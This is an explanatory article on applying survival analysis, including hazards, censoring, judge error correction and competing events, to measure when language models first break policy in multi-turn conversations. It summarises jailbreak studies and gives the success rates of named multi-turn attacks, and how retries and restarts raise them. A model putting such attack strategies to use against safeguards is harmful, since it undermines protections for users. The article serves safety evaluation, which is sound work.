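# Survival analysis of multi-turn conversations with language models

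## Why the risk of a conversation differs from the risk of a reply

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes until something happens, such as a disease coming back, a machine breaking or a borrower defaulting. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They use it to estimate how far a conversation gets before the model first does something it should not do, and how likely that is at each point. The failure rate for single replies is not enough to work this out, because a long conversation gives the model many chances to fail. A risk that looks negligible for one reply can add up to more than half over a hundred replies.

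### Turns, violations and judges

A multi-turn conversation is a sequence of turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply. The model generates each reply from the new message and all earlier messages and replies, so its input at the tenth turn differs from its input at the first.

A policy violation is a reply, or in some studies a whole conversation, that breaks a stated rule on what the model may provide, such as a rule against giving working instructions for a fraud. Much of the data comes from jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into a forbidden reply. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over several messages, and the first few are often harmless on their own.

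A judge decides which replies break the rule. The judge may be a person, but in most of the recent studies it is another language model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to score every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5 and treats a score of 4 or more as a successful jailbreak. Judges make mistakes fairly often. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, ran Llama 3.1 70B as a judge on 749 cases that people had already labelled. Its verdict matched the human label in 76.5% of cases and differed in 17.1%, and the remaining 6.4% were inconclusive.

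Such a test is usually summarized by the attack success rate, the share of attempts or conversations that end in a violation, whatever the turn. In *SoK*, a harmful request counts toward the rate if at least one reply reaches the threshold within the allowed number of turns. Under that rule, allowing more turns can raise the rate for the same attack on the same model but cannot lower it. Partly for this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, does not directly compare published success rates. The studies differ in turn limits, judges and stopping rules, among other things. Some count a single harmful reply as a success, while others require a completed harmful task.

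Attack success rates tend to rise with the number of turns. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, compared harmful requests from its six-turn dialogues with single-message attacks in the same categories. In the five categories where single messages did worst, the gain from using six turns was as much as 44.8%. This is good evidence that testing one message at a time understates what an attacker can get, but weaker evidence about how risk builds up over a conversation. The six-turn dialogues and the single messages use different wording, and comparing two sets of prompts does not show how much risk the fourth or the sixth turn contributed.

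### Hazard and survival

To get at the turns themselves, let T be the turn at which the first violation happens. The hazard at turn t is the probability that the first violation happens at that turn, given that none has happened before:

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

The condition after the bar limits the hazard at each turn to conversations that have not already broken the policy. Suppose a tester starts 1,000 conversations, 50 of them break the policy at turn 1, and another 19 break it for the first time at turn 2. The hazard at turn 1 is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. The hazard at turn 2 is 19 out of the 950 remaining conversations, or 2%.

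*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of illicit requests to language-model agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), expresses the same idea in terms of attack strategies, as the probability that the next strategy breaks the agent if it has resisted every earlier one. Some papers report hazards without using the word. *TAF-MED* (2026) runs scripted three-turn medical conversations in which the user says they intend to treat themselves, and one of its measures is the probability of an unsafe third reply when the first two were safe. This probability is h(3) if the event is the first unsafe reply.

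The survival function S(t) is the probability that no violation has happened by the end of turn t, and it follows from the hazards by multiplication:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With the numbers above, S(2) is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, which matches the 931 of 1,000 conversations that are still clean. Rodríguez explains in *Discrete Time Models* that to get through the second period, one must first get through the first, then through the second given the first, and so on. His S(t) is the probability of reaching t, so his product stops one step earlier. Breheny warns in *Survival Data Analysis* that both conventions are used. One minus S(t) is the cumulative risk, the probability that the violation has happened by turn t.

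A conversation is censored when observation stops before the event, for instance because the test has reached its turn limit. The last observed turn then gives only a lower bound on the time of the event.

### One per cent per turn

In this example, a model has a hazard of 1% at every turn. Both the figure and the assumption that it never changes are invented for the arithmetic.

| Turns | Cumulative risk, 1 − 0.99^t | Sum of the hazards |
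|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 200% |

If each turn has a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation passes one half at turn 69. To keep the risk of a hundred-turn conversation to 1%, an operator would need a hazard of about 0.01%, or one violation in ten thousand turns. A test on a few hundred single messages cannot reliably distinguish that rate from zero. The same arithmetic applies to the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in a hundred, and its errors are independent, then 39.5% of safe fifty-turn conversations will contain at least one false alarm.

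The last column shows the sum of the hazards. At ten turns the sum is close to the true cumulative risk, but it reaches 100% at turn 100 and exceeds 100% after that, which is impossible for a probability. The sum is too high because later hazards apply to fewer and fewer conversations. Only 61% are still clean when turn 50 begins, so the 1% hazard there adds just 0.6 percentage points to the cumulative risk.

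A related sum adds up the share of replies that break the policy at each turn, including replies in conversations that have already failed. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to resist multi-turn attacks, defines the risk of a dialogue this way. The sum is the expected number of unsafe replies, so a conversation with three unsafe replies counts three times. The probability of at least one violation is never larger than this sum (the union bound) and can be much smaller.

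How far a conversation's risk falls below the sum of the per-turn risks depends on whether the violations occur in the same conversations. Each case below has 100 two-turn conversations that continue after a violation, with ten violations at turn 1 and ten at turn 2, so the per-turn risks sum to 20%.

| Where the ten violations at turn 2 occur | h(2) | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| In the ten conversations that failed at turn 1 | 0 of 90 = 0% | 10% |
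| One in those ten, nine among the other 90 | 9 of 90 = 10% | 19% |
| All among the other 90 | 10 of 90 = 11.1% | 20% |

The product formula gives the right answer in all three rows if one uses the hazard from the middle column. It does not require the turns to be independent. People sometimes think it does, probably because they have seen it with the same p in every factor, as in repeated throws of a die. The calculation assumes independence only if one replaces the hazard with the share of all replies at that turn that are bad. That share is 10% at turn 2 in every row, so the answer is then 19% in all three.

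The formula requires few assumptions, but it does require the hazard at each turn, measured among conversations that have reached that turn without a violation. A test with opening messages measures only h(1). Raising 1 − h(1) to the fiftieth power to estimate the chance that a fifty-turn conversation has no violation assumes that the model is as safe at turn 50, with forty-nine turns of history, as it is at the start. It may be safer or less safe, and the evidence on how hazards change over turns is mixed.

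A weaker assumption is enough to give a lower bound. *TRACE* proves that if the hazard is at least p at every turn, the probability of at least one unsafe turn in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)^T. The hazard can otherwise vary from turn to turn and depend on the history in any way. If it never falls below 1%, the risk over a hundred turns is at least 63.4%.

### Two models with the same success rate

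Suppose two models both have an attack success rate of 40% on the same test of eight-turn conversations. The first fails only at turn 1, so its hazard is 40% at that turn and zero afterwards. The second has a constant hazard of about 6.2% per turn, which leaves 0.938⁸ ≈ 60% of conversations without a failure after eight turns.

The first model's cumulative risk is 40% after one turn and still 40% after four, while the second's rises from 6.2% to 22.5%, so the second is the better choice for a service with short exchanges. If the hazards stay the same beyond the eighth turn, which an eight-turn test cannot establish, the second model has the higher risk by turn 16, at 64% compared with 40% for the first. A check on the first turn would catch every violation by the first model, but fewer than one in six of those the second model commits within eight turns.

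Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) argue in *Time-to-Inconsistency* that a single static score cannot separate a model that gives way at once under mild pressure from one that holds for many turns and then degrades. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak separately from the round in which the jailbreak happened. Four of its 15 conversations (26.7%) ended in a jailbreak. Three of the four happened in round 1, and the reported average round of 1.25 puts the fourth in round 2. A reader who saw only the 26.7% could wrongly assume that the jailbreaks took many rounds of pressure. Fifteen conversations are too few to show whether this pattern holds elsewhere, and the paper treats it as an observation about its own data.

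### From life tables to chatbots

Survival analysis is much older than language models. Kaplan and Meier (1958) showed in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* how to estimate the proportion of a population that survives past a given time when some members drop out of observation first. They called the event of interest a death and dropping out a loss. Their estimate needs no assumption about the shape of the survival curve. In *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, Cox (1972) extended their results to examine what makes failure come sooner or later. In his model, each individual's features multiply the hazard by a factor, and the underlying hazard can take any form over time.

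Dialogue researchers used survival analysis well before the current chatbots. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020), in *Spot The Bot*, measured how many exchanges a chatbot could last before human judges recognised it as a machine. Some of their chatbots were built on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, so the study could count as a first application to language models, although the event was recognition as a bot rather than a broken rule. De Kock and Vlachos (2021), in *Survival text regression for time-to-event prediction in conversations*, studied discussions between people on Wikipedia's talk pages. In one of their tasks the event was a personal attack, which occurred in 1,569 of 3,466 conversations, and the rest were treated as censored. Earlier work had tried to predict whether a discussion would turn nasty, but they tried to predict when, so that moderators could go first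 to the conversations at most immediate risk.

Work on failures in the safety and reliability of language models starts in 2025. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, proposed counting how many times a model has to answer a prompt before it gives an unsafe answer. If the answers are independent draws, this count has a one-to-one relation to the probability of an unsafe answer and adds nothing to it. The count becomes useful when an attacker changes the prompt after each refusal, because there is then no single probability to estimate, but the time of the first failure is still well defined.

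These papers and their successors use the same method to study mostly different events. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, which covers nine models, the event is the first wrong answer after a correct one, under pressure from the user. Topol studies jailbreaks and measures time by how often the same prompt is repeated, each time in a fresh conversation, so no history builds up. In *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which covers models that take images as well as text, the event is the first turn whose safety score falls below a threshold. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) looks at agents that abandon a commitment to wait, and the event is the first step at which the agent makes a claim instead. Because the events differ, a hazard from one of these studies cannot be used in place of a hazard from another.

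Few papers measure policy violations in ordinary use, where violations are presumably rare and the logs are private. *Time-to-Inconsistency* takes its follow-up messages from templates written to unsettle the model, *TAF-MED* uses scripted conversations, and Topol takes his prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. A hazard estimated from HarmBench prompts is probably much too high for a student asking for help with homework, and it could well be too low for an attacker who adapts each message to the last refusal.

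## Defining the failure, the clock and the end of observation

To estimate a hazard from transcripts, a researcher has to decide which reply counts as the failure, what counts as one unit of time, which conversations to include and how to treat those that stop early. Published studies make these choices differently. In one example below, the same model fails in 3% or 35% of dialogues, depending on the definition.

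### The event

The basic methods of survival analysis use each conversation only up to the first event. This loses nothing when the event ends the conversation, as in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, where an agent's claim ends the episode and so no agent can fail twice. But a chatbot can give a forbidden answer at turn 3 and refuse at turn 4, and these methods would ignore the refusal.

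*SaFeR-Steer* shows how much the failure rate depends on whether unsafe replies are counted at any turn or only at the last. After safety training, a model with 7 billion parameters gave at least one unsafe reply in 28.2% of the test dialogues, but only 3.4% of the dialogues ended with one. Before the training, the figures were 67.9% and 44.3%. If the unsafe reply contains instructions for a fraud, the rate for any turn is the relevant one, since the user keeps the instructions whatever the model says next. The rate for the last turn is more useful for mistakes that a later reply can correct, such as unsafe medical advice. To study recovery, a tester has to continue the conversation after the unsafe reply and estimate a second hazard, the probability that the model returns to safe replies at a given turn.

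The event can also be a property of the conversation as a whole. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, allows for judges that score only the latest reply and judges that score the whole history so far. Scoring single replies gives the exact turn of a violation but can miss harm spread over harmless-looking messages, which scoring the history can catch. Finding the turn of the violation with a history judge requires running it on the transcript up to turn 1, then up to turn 2, and so on, and recording the first version that breaks the rule. A single verdict on the finished transcript shows only that the violation happened at some turn before the end.

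*SaFeR-Steer* mainly scores each dialogue as a whole, and a dialogue passes if its replies average at least 2.8 out of 3 for safety. The trained 7-billion-parameter model fails in 35.1% of dialogues by this measure, in 28.2% if any unsafe reply counts as failure, and in 3.4% if only the last turn counts.

A severity threshold turns the judge's score into an event. In the survival analysis of *SaFeR-Steer*, the scores run from −3 to 3 and the event is the first score below 2. The judge's instructions reserve negative scores for risky or harmful content. A bare refusal gets 0, a "no" without any alternative gets 1, and a correct refusal that lectures the user gets 2. With the threshold at 2, a model that refuses too curtly has therefore "failed". The paper also reports the probability of surviving ten turns at other thresholds:

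| Event: first score below | Worst-case addition to the event | S(10), trained model | S(10), original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Risky or harmful content only | 80% | 9% |
| 1 | Bare refusals | 74% | 5% |
| 2 | A "no" without an alternative | 71% | 4% |
| 3 | Correct refusals that lecture | 42% | 2% |

The trained model has a much higher survival probability than the other model at every threshold, so the choice of threshold doesn't change which model does better. It does change the trained model's own survival probability, which drops most when lectures are counted as failures. The 80% figure is the closest of the four to the probability of no policy violation.

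*PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow a particular company's rules. A judge scores each reply from 1 to 5, and the paper reports both a strict violation rate (a score of 5) and a borderline rate (4 or more). In single-message tests, the borderline rate is three to six times the strict rate. For GPT-4o without the company's rules in its instructions, the borderline rate is 37.6% and the strict rate is 9.6%.

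Lowering the harm threshold on a fixed set of transcripts can make the first event earlier, but never later. Testers who stop each run at the first event should therefore use the most serious level they want to study. If they continue a run until the first harm score of 5, they can rescore it to find when it first reached 4, but if they stop at the first 4, they cannot know when a 5 would have come.

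### The clock

An attacker often gets more replies from the model than the final transcript contains, so measuring time in turns, the obvious unit, can miss some of them. A retry replaces the attacker's current message with a new version, and a restart goes back to an earlier turn or to the beginning. A violation at turn 4 may therefore come after a dozen replies.

Allowing retries changes what the hazard at a turn means. Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of breaking the policy, independently of the others. If the attacker may retry each message three times, the model produces up to four replies per turn, and the hazard per turn is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%. Someone who mistook this for the chance that a single reply breaks the policy would overestimate that chance by a factor of nearly four.

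Zhang and colleagues measured how retries and restarts affect comparisons between attacks. They ran five attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, first with the settings from each attack's original paper and up to 50 interactions with the model. Then they gave every attack the same limited budget of at most ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. They also varied the judge. Each attack has its own judge, and as a stricter test they counted a success only if three judges agreed. The success rates against GPT-4o were as follows:

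| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo, which steers a harmless conversation step by step towards the forbidden request, ranks fourth in the first column and first in the last. ActorBreaker loses more than half its successes when it can no longer switch to a new approach after a failure. Chain of Attack loses much more against GPT-5, where its success rate under its own judge falls from 81.1% to 45.9%. Crescendo's small gain under the limited budget is probably chance, since the rates are uncertain by several percentage points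 with only 159 requests.

The turn limit is therefore not enough to interpret a success rate, because a "ten-turn attack" could involve ten replies or fifty. Zhang and colleagues recommend that studies report and control the whole budget, and a survival curve does this if it counts replies from the target model. The curve for an attack with restarts then continues to fifty replies, and readers can compare it with the others at ten replies.

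The number of separate attempts matters in the same way. Varshney and colleagues tried up to five strategies against each rule, with up to seven turns per strategy, and counted the rule as broken if any strategy worked. GPT-4o failed on 25.1% of rules. That figure is consistent with failure in anywhere from 5% to 25% of individual conversations, depending on whether one strategy or all five worked on each broken rule. The paper contrasts the 25.1% with a 0.2% failure rate for single messages, but part of that gap comes from allowing up to 35 attempts instead of one. Adding turns alone did not raise the failure rate. In scripted dialogues with two to four permitted requests before the forbidden one, GPT-4o failed in 0.1% of cases.

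In *MultiBreak*, the clock is the number of times a tester runs the same scripted dialogue. With a GPT model as the judge, the success rate against a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rises from 26.6% after one trial to 66.5% after five and 77.9% after ten. If every dialogue had the same 26.6% chance in each trial, the rate after ten would be 95.5%. The lower observed rate suggests that some dialogues succeed easily and others rarely, so one cannot extrapolate later success rates from the first trial.

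Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, object that the usual rate gives the same credit to an attack that succeeds on the first call to the model and one that needs hundreds. Each extra call also gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. Their alternative reduces the credit for a success according to the number of extra calls K and an upper limit N:

credit = 1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²

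A success on the first call scores 1, and a success that uses the whole budget scores 0.8. The results show a weakness of combining success and time in a single score. For PAIR, an attack that rewrites its prompt up to 20 times, the discounted rate is exactly 0.8 times the raw rate on all three models tested, for instance 48% instead of 60%. The formula gives that result when every success is counted as using the full budget, and Menon and Cheng report that PAIR used all 20 iterations. The discount therefore reflects how long the attack ran, not when it first worked. Dividing by N also gives 20 calls by PAIR the same penalty as 250 calls by another attack. A plot of the cumulative share of requests broken after each call would avoid both problems and would not require choosing the 0.2 penalty.

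Time can also be measured in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write text. Tokens would suit a comparison between models whose replies differ greatly in length, because a long reply has more room for a violation. Whatever the unit, it must be the same for everything in the comparison. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) states that hazards can be estimated only if researchers fix the unit in advance and apply it identically across conditions.

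### Which conversations enter the study

Li and colleagues define the event as the first wrong answer under pressure, and they keep only the conversations in which the model's initial answer was correct. The restriction fits their question, because a model must first give a correct answer before it can abandon one. It also means that each of their nine models is analyzed on a different set of questions, and the sets for weaker models are probably easier.

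Suppose two models each receive 1,000 questions. Model A answers 900 correctly at first and keeps 50% of those answers correct through eight turns. Model B answers 600 correctly and keeps 60% of them correct. B has the better survival curve, but A ends with 450 answers that stayed correct throughout and B with 360. Anyone choosing between the models needs each one's initial accuracy as well as its survival curve. A fairer test of resistance to pressure would use only questions that both models answered correctly at first.

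In a safety study, the equivalent step is to drop conversations in which the model breaks its policy on the opening message. This removes h(1) from the curve, so a model that fails on 40% of opening messages and never afterwards would get a perfect score. Test design can have a similar effect. *SaFeR-Steer* dialogues begin safely and introduce the risk later, so a low hazard at their first turn does not measure how the model handles a harmful opening.

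*MultiBreak* selects in the opposite direction. Its algorithm generates multi-turn attacks, tries them on several models and keeps those that succeed often enough. It also rewrites borderline cases and keeps the ones that then succeed. This is a sensible way to collect 10,389 strong attacks, but the resulting success rates would overstate how often an attacker's first draft works, because the attacks were already selected for success.

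### Judge errors over many turns

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its errors are independent, 18.2% of wholly safe 20-turn conversations will appear to contain a violation. The share is lower if the errors cluster. It falls to 1% in the extreme case, where the judge flags every reply in one safe conversation out of a hundred and none in the rest.

False positives distort the estimated risk most when real violations are rare. If the true hazard is 0.5% per turn and a judge catches every violation but flags 1% of safe replies, the measured hazard is about 1.5%, and two out of three first events are false. Over 20 turns, the cumulative risk appears to be 26.0% when it is really 9.5%. Missed violations make the risk look lower, because the event is recorded too late or not at all.

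Measured error rates are often much higher than 1%. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compared its judge with human labels on 500 replies. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 safe replies (13.7%) and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones (1.6%). In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then added harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger. A model that refuses in this style will tend to do so in every turn, which is one reason to expect the judge's errors to cluster.

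*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compared several combinations of judges on replies to jailbreak prompts. The best combination still flagged 37.9% of safe replies as hazardous and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. The developers had tuned it to miss few hazards, accepting more false alarms. They warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to grade systems relative to a common reference.

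Such relative grading works only if the judge makes similar errors on each system, which is not always true. In *MultiBreak*, human labellers checked Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on replies from five models. It had wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless replies from DeepSeek-7B and none of those from GPT-4.1-mini. A GPT-based judge wrongly flagged none of DeepSeek-7B's replies but agreed with the humans in only 13.4% of cases, so it must have missed nearly all the harmful ones. A difference between two models' survival curves could easily come from a difference in the judge's accuracy on their replies.

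Retries make judge errors a bigger problem because each extra reply gives the judge another chance to be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined 6,642 replies from five attacks on four models that an automatic judge had marked as harmful. Human labellers confirmed 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its counts and its description of the scores support the 22%.) One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at the same request. If a search that long stops at the first flagged reply, there is a good chance that the reply was wrongly flagged. The 22% should not be applied to ordinary conversations, because the attacks' heavy sampling helped to produce it.

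### Reducing and correcting judge errors

For survival data, the most efficient check is to have a person read the first flagged reply in each conversation. If the person rejects that flag, they move on to the next one, which is possible only if the test continued after the first flag. Varshney and colleagues end the conversation at the first score of 5, so if that score is wrong, there are no later turns to search for the real event, and the conversation has to be treated as censored at that turn.

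Checking only flagged replies cannot reveal missed violations, so the auditor also needs a random sample of unflagged ones. Human labels are also imperfect. Varshney and colleagues measured agreement on replies from GPT-4o using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They found a kappa of 0.73 between two human annotators and 0.51 between humans and the judge.

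A cheaper option is to count a failure only when two judges both flag a reply. If each judge flags 1% of safe replies and their errors are independent, both will flag about one in 10,000 safe replies, and only 0.2% of safe 20-turn conversations will appear to fail. However, this rule misses more violations, because two judges that each catch 90% will both flag only 81%. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since both judges may react to the same alarming words.

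In Zhang and colleagues' results in the table above, requiring three judges to agree cuts Foot-In-The-Door's success rate from 86.8% to 17.6%, but Crescendo's only from 74.2% to 64.8%. Without human labels, we cannot tell how much of each drop comes from removing false alarms and how much from rejecting real successes.

In *SaFeR-Steer*, the judge matched human pass-or-fail decisions on 89% of 200 dialogues, close to the 91% agreement between humans. This is good support for the paper's pass rates, but it does not guarantee correct event times, because two raters can agree that a dialogue failed and disagree about the turn in which it failed.

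Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, instead accept the judge's errors and correct for them. People label a sample of replies that the judge has also scored. Applied to violations, the sample gives the judge's sensitivity (the share of real violations it flags) and specificity (the share of safe replies it passes). If p is the share of all replies that the judge flags, the corrected share is

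(p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The error rates from *SARSteer* give a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 86.3%. If a judge with these rates flags 20% of replies in a new test, the corrected violation rate is 7.4%. If it flags 10%, the formula gives −4.4%, which is impossible and in practice is set to zero. A negative result means the judge flagged fewer replies than its false alarms alone should have produced, either by chance or because its error rate changed.

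The correction adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate θ, for n replies scored by the judge and a labelled sample of m₀ safe and m₁ violating replies:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

When violations are rare, θ² is tiny, and the middle term dominates once n is large. Most of the human labelling should then go to safe replies. For a judge with 99% specificity and 90% sensitivity, reaching a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 3,100 labelled safe replies. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labels produce a confidence interval ten percentage points wide, which would be too wide to be useful for a hazard of 1% or 2%.

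The formula also corrects a share of replies, not a survival curve. A judge's mistake at turn 3 changes which conversations appear violation-free at turn 4, so correcting the timing of each conversation's first violation requires either an additional model of the judge's errors or an audit.

Applying error rates measured on one model's labelled replies to other models can reverse a comparison, so that the worse model appears better with high apparent confidence. Fiedler (2026) shows this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* and finds such a reversal in real data from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A shared correction is dangerous when error rates differ between models as much as Llama Guard's false-alarm rates, which were 60% on one model and 0% on another.

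### Conversations that stop early

Every test limits the number of turns. Varshney and colleagues stop after seven turns, Li and colleagues after eight follow-ups, and *SaFeR-Steer* after ten turns. A conversation that reaches the limit without an event is censored at that turn, so it provides evidence of safety only for the turns observed.

Censoring of this kind does little harm because the tester set the limit before the conversation began, so it cannot depend on how the conversation went. Bouke requires this independence for treating an exhausted budget as censoring. He adds that an AI agent that knows its budget may behave differently as the end approaches. The estimates remain valid for that budget but may not hold for a longer one. Of the 102 safety evaluations of agents he reviewed, 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failure, so the hazard of either cannot be recovered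 from their published results.

In ordinary use, a conversation ends when the user stops or a filter cuts it off, often for reasons related to the risk of failure. A user may give up after the model refuses a request, and a filter ends the chats that look dangerous. The conversations that continue are then no longer typical of those that began. Statisticians call this informative censoring, because the end of observation carries information about what would have happened next.

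The bias can go either way. If a filter removes the riskiest conversations, the hazard among the remaining ones is lower than it would have been for the whole group. The hazard is higher if most ordinary users lose interest after five turns and determined attackers stay. A user may also abandon one chat after a refusal and immediately open another. A log organized by conversation then records a safe ending and a new start, even though the same person is making a second attempt.

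### Competing events

Whether a departure counts as censoring depends on the question. If an operator wants to know how many real conversations will contain a violation, departure is a competing event, because no violation can occur after the user leaves. The quantity to estimate is then the cumulative incidence function, the probability that a violation has happened by turn t when other endings can come first.

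Let v(k) be the probability of a violation at turn k and d(k) the probability of a departure, both for conversations still in progress when turn k begins. The cumulative incidence of violations is

F(t) = Σ v(k) × [1 − v(1) − d(1)] × … × [1 − v(k − 1) − d(k − 1)], summed over k from 1 to t

Each term is the probability that the conversation reaches turn k and then has its violation there. Bouke uses the same standard formula for agents that can finish a task, stop safely or overstep their limits. If the hazards are constant, it simplifies to

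F(t) = v/(v + d) × [1 − (1 − v − d)ᵗ]

If the violation hazard is 2% per turn and the departure hazard is 18% per turn, a fifth of the remaining conversations end at each turn.

| Turn | Violation by this turn if every conversation lasted | Violation by this turn in conversations as held | Still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 8.9% | 10.7% |
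| 20 | 33.2% | 9.9% | 1.2% |

If every conversation lasted 20 turns, 33.2% would contain a violation. In actual use, 9.9% do, and in 89% the user leaves before a violation occurs. An operator estimating how many incidents to expect from a million conversations needs the 9.9% figure. The 33.2% figure is more useful for judging how well the model itself withstands 20 turns, for example before using it in a service where long conversations are normal.

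Analysts who treat departures as censored and apply the usual survival formula get the 33.2%, which is wrong only if they report it as the share of real conversations that fail. Treating the 9.9% as a property of the model is also a mistake. If a more engaging design lowers the departure hazard to 5%, the share of conversations with a violation by turn 20 rises to 21.9%, although the model is as likely to break its policy at each turn as before.

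The share of runs that have failed by a given turn depends on the size of the two hazards as well as their ratio. Bouke compares two processes in which failure and successful completion are equally likely at each step. With hazards of 1% each, about 9% of runs have failed by step 10. With hazards of 10% each, about 45% have failed, because many more runs have ended by then. In both processes, the share that fails approaches 50% if there is no limit on the number of steps.

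### Weighting for those who left

The 9.9% figure counts only what happened, so it requires no assumption about why people leave. The 33.2% figure depends on the assumption that people who left would have had the same hazard as those who stayed. When departures depend on the conversation, a common remedy is inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting, which gives extra weight to conversations that continued even though similar ones usually ended.

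Suppose 200 conversations have passed turn 1 without a violation. The model refused a request in 100 of them, and 80 of those users left. The other 100 users got an answer, and all stayed. At turn 2, the model breaks its policy in 6 of the 20 conversations that continued after a refusal and in 2 of the other 100. The raw hazard is 8 out of 120, or 6.7%.

A refused user had a 20% chance of remaining, so each of the 20 who did remain gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and represents five refused users. Users who were not refused get a weight of 1. The weighted number of violations is 6 × 5 + 2 = 32 out of 200, so the estimated hazard at turn 2 if nobody had left is 16%. Over several turns, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of remaining at each turn and uses the inverse of the product as the weight. Each probability is usually estimated from the conversation so far with a regression model.

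The 16% estimate is right only if the 80 refused users who left would have fared like the 20 who stayed. If those 20 were unusually determined attackers, the estimate is too high, and weighting cannot correct for a difference the log does not record. Weighted estimates also become unstable when users rarely stay, since a conversation with a 2% chance of continuing gets a weight of 50.

The weighting method fails completely when some kinds of conversation never continue. If a filter ends every chat above a certain risk score, no comparable chat remains to receive the extra weight. A tester can solve this in an experiment by letting the filter record its score without ending the chat. In Bouke's terms, a monitor that ends the run is a competing event, while one that only observes does not change the process.

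## Estimating the survival curve from transcripts

Once a judge has labelled the replies, the survival analysis needs only the turn at which observation ends and whether it ended because of a violation. A conversation with its first violation at turn 3 is recorded as "turn 3, violation", even if it went on to turn 9. A conversation with no violations whose user left after the third reply is recorded as "turn 3, censored".

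### From transcripts to a life table

A life table summarizes these records turn by turn. The number at risk at a turn is the number of conversations that have reached it without a violation. Subtracting that turn's violations and departures gives the number at risk at the next turn. The table below shows these counts for an invented test of 100 conversations with a limit of four turns.

| Turn | At risk | Violations | Leave after the reply | Estimated hazard | Estimated survival |
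|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 85 | 6 | 9 | 7.1% | 83.6% |
| 3 | 70 | 7 | 13 | 10.0% | 75.3% |
| 4 | 50 | 5 | – | 10.0% | 67.8% |

The other 45 conversations are still clean when the test ends, so they are censored at turn 4.

At turn 2, the estimated hazard is 6/85 = 7.1%. The denominator includes the nine users who left after the second reply, because the model could have broken its policy in that reply.

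### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Dividing violations by the number at risk is the obvious way to estimate a hazard, and it is also the maximum-likelihood estimate. Suppose n conversations are at risk and each has the same unknown probability h of failing at this turn. If they fail independently, the probability that a particular d of them fail and the rest stay clean is hᵈ(1 − h)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, which is largest when h = d/n. Putting d/n into the product formula for survival gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

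Ŝ(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

For the table, this is 0.900 × 0.929 × 0.900 × 0.900 = 0.678, so the estimated risk by turn 4 is 32.2%.

Two simple shortcuts give biased estimates of the risk of a violation in a full four-turn conversation. Dividing the 28 violations by the 100 conversations gives 28%, the share of conversations that actually contained a violation. This is too low as an estimate of the risk because it treats the 27 people who left early as if they had stayed and seen no violation. Dropping those 27 and dividing 28 by 73 gives 38.4%, which is too high because it ignores the violation-free turns they completed.

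The Kaplan–Meier estimate gives extra weight to the conversations that continue, to account for those that stopped. After turn 1, 90 conversations are clean and 85 continue, so each of the 85 represents 90/85 = 1.06 conversations, and the six violations at turn 2 count as 6.35. By turn 4, each remaining conversation represents 1.51, and the five violations there count as 7.53. Over the four turns, the weighted violations add up to 10 + 6.35 + 8.36 + 7.53 = 32.24 per hundred conversations, which matches the earlier 32.2%.

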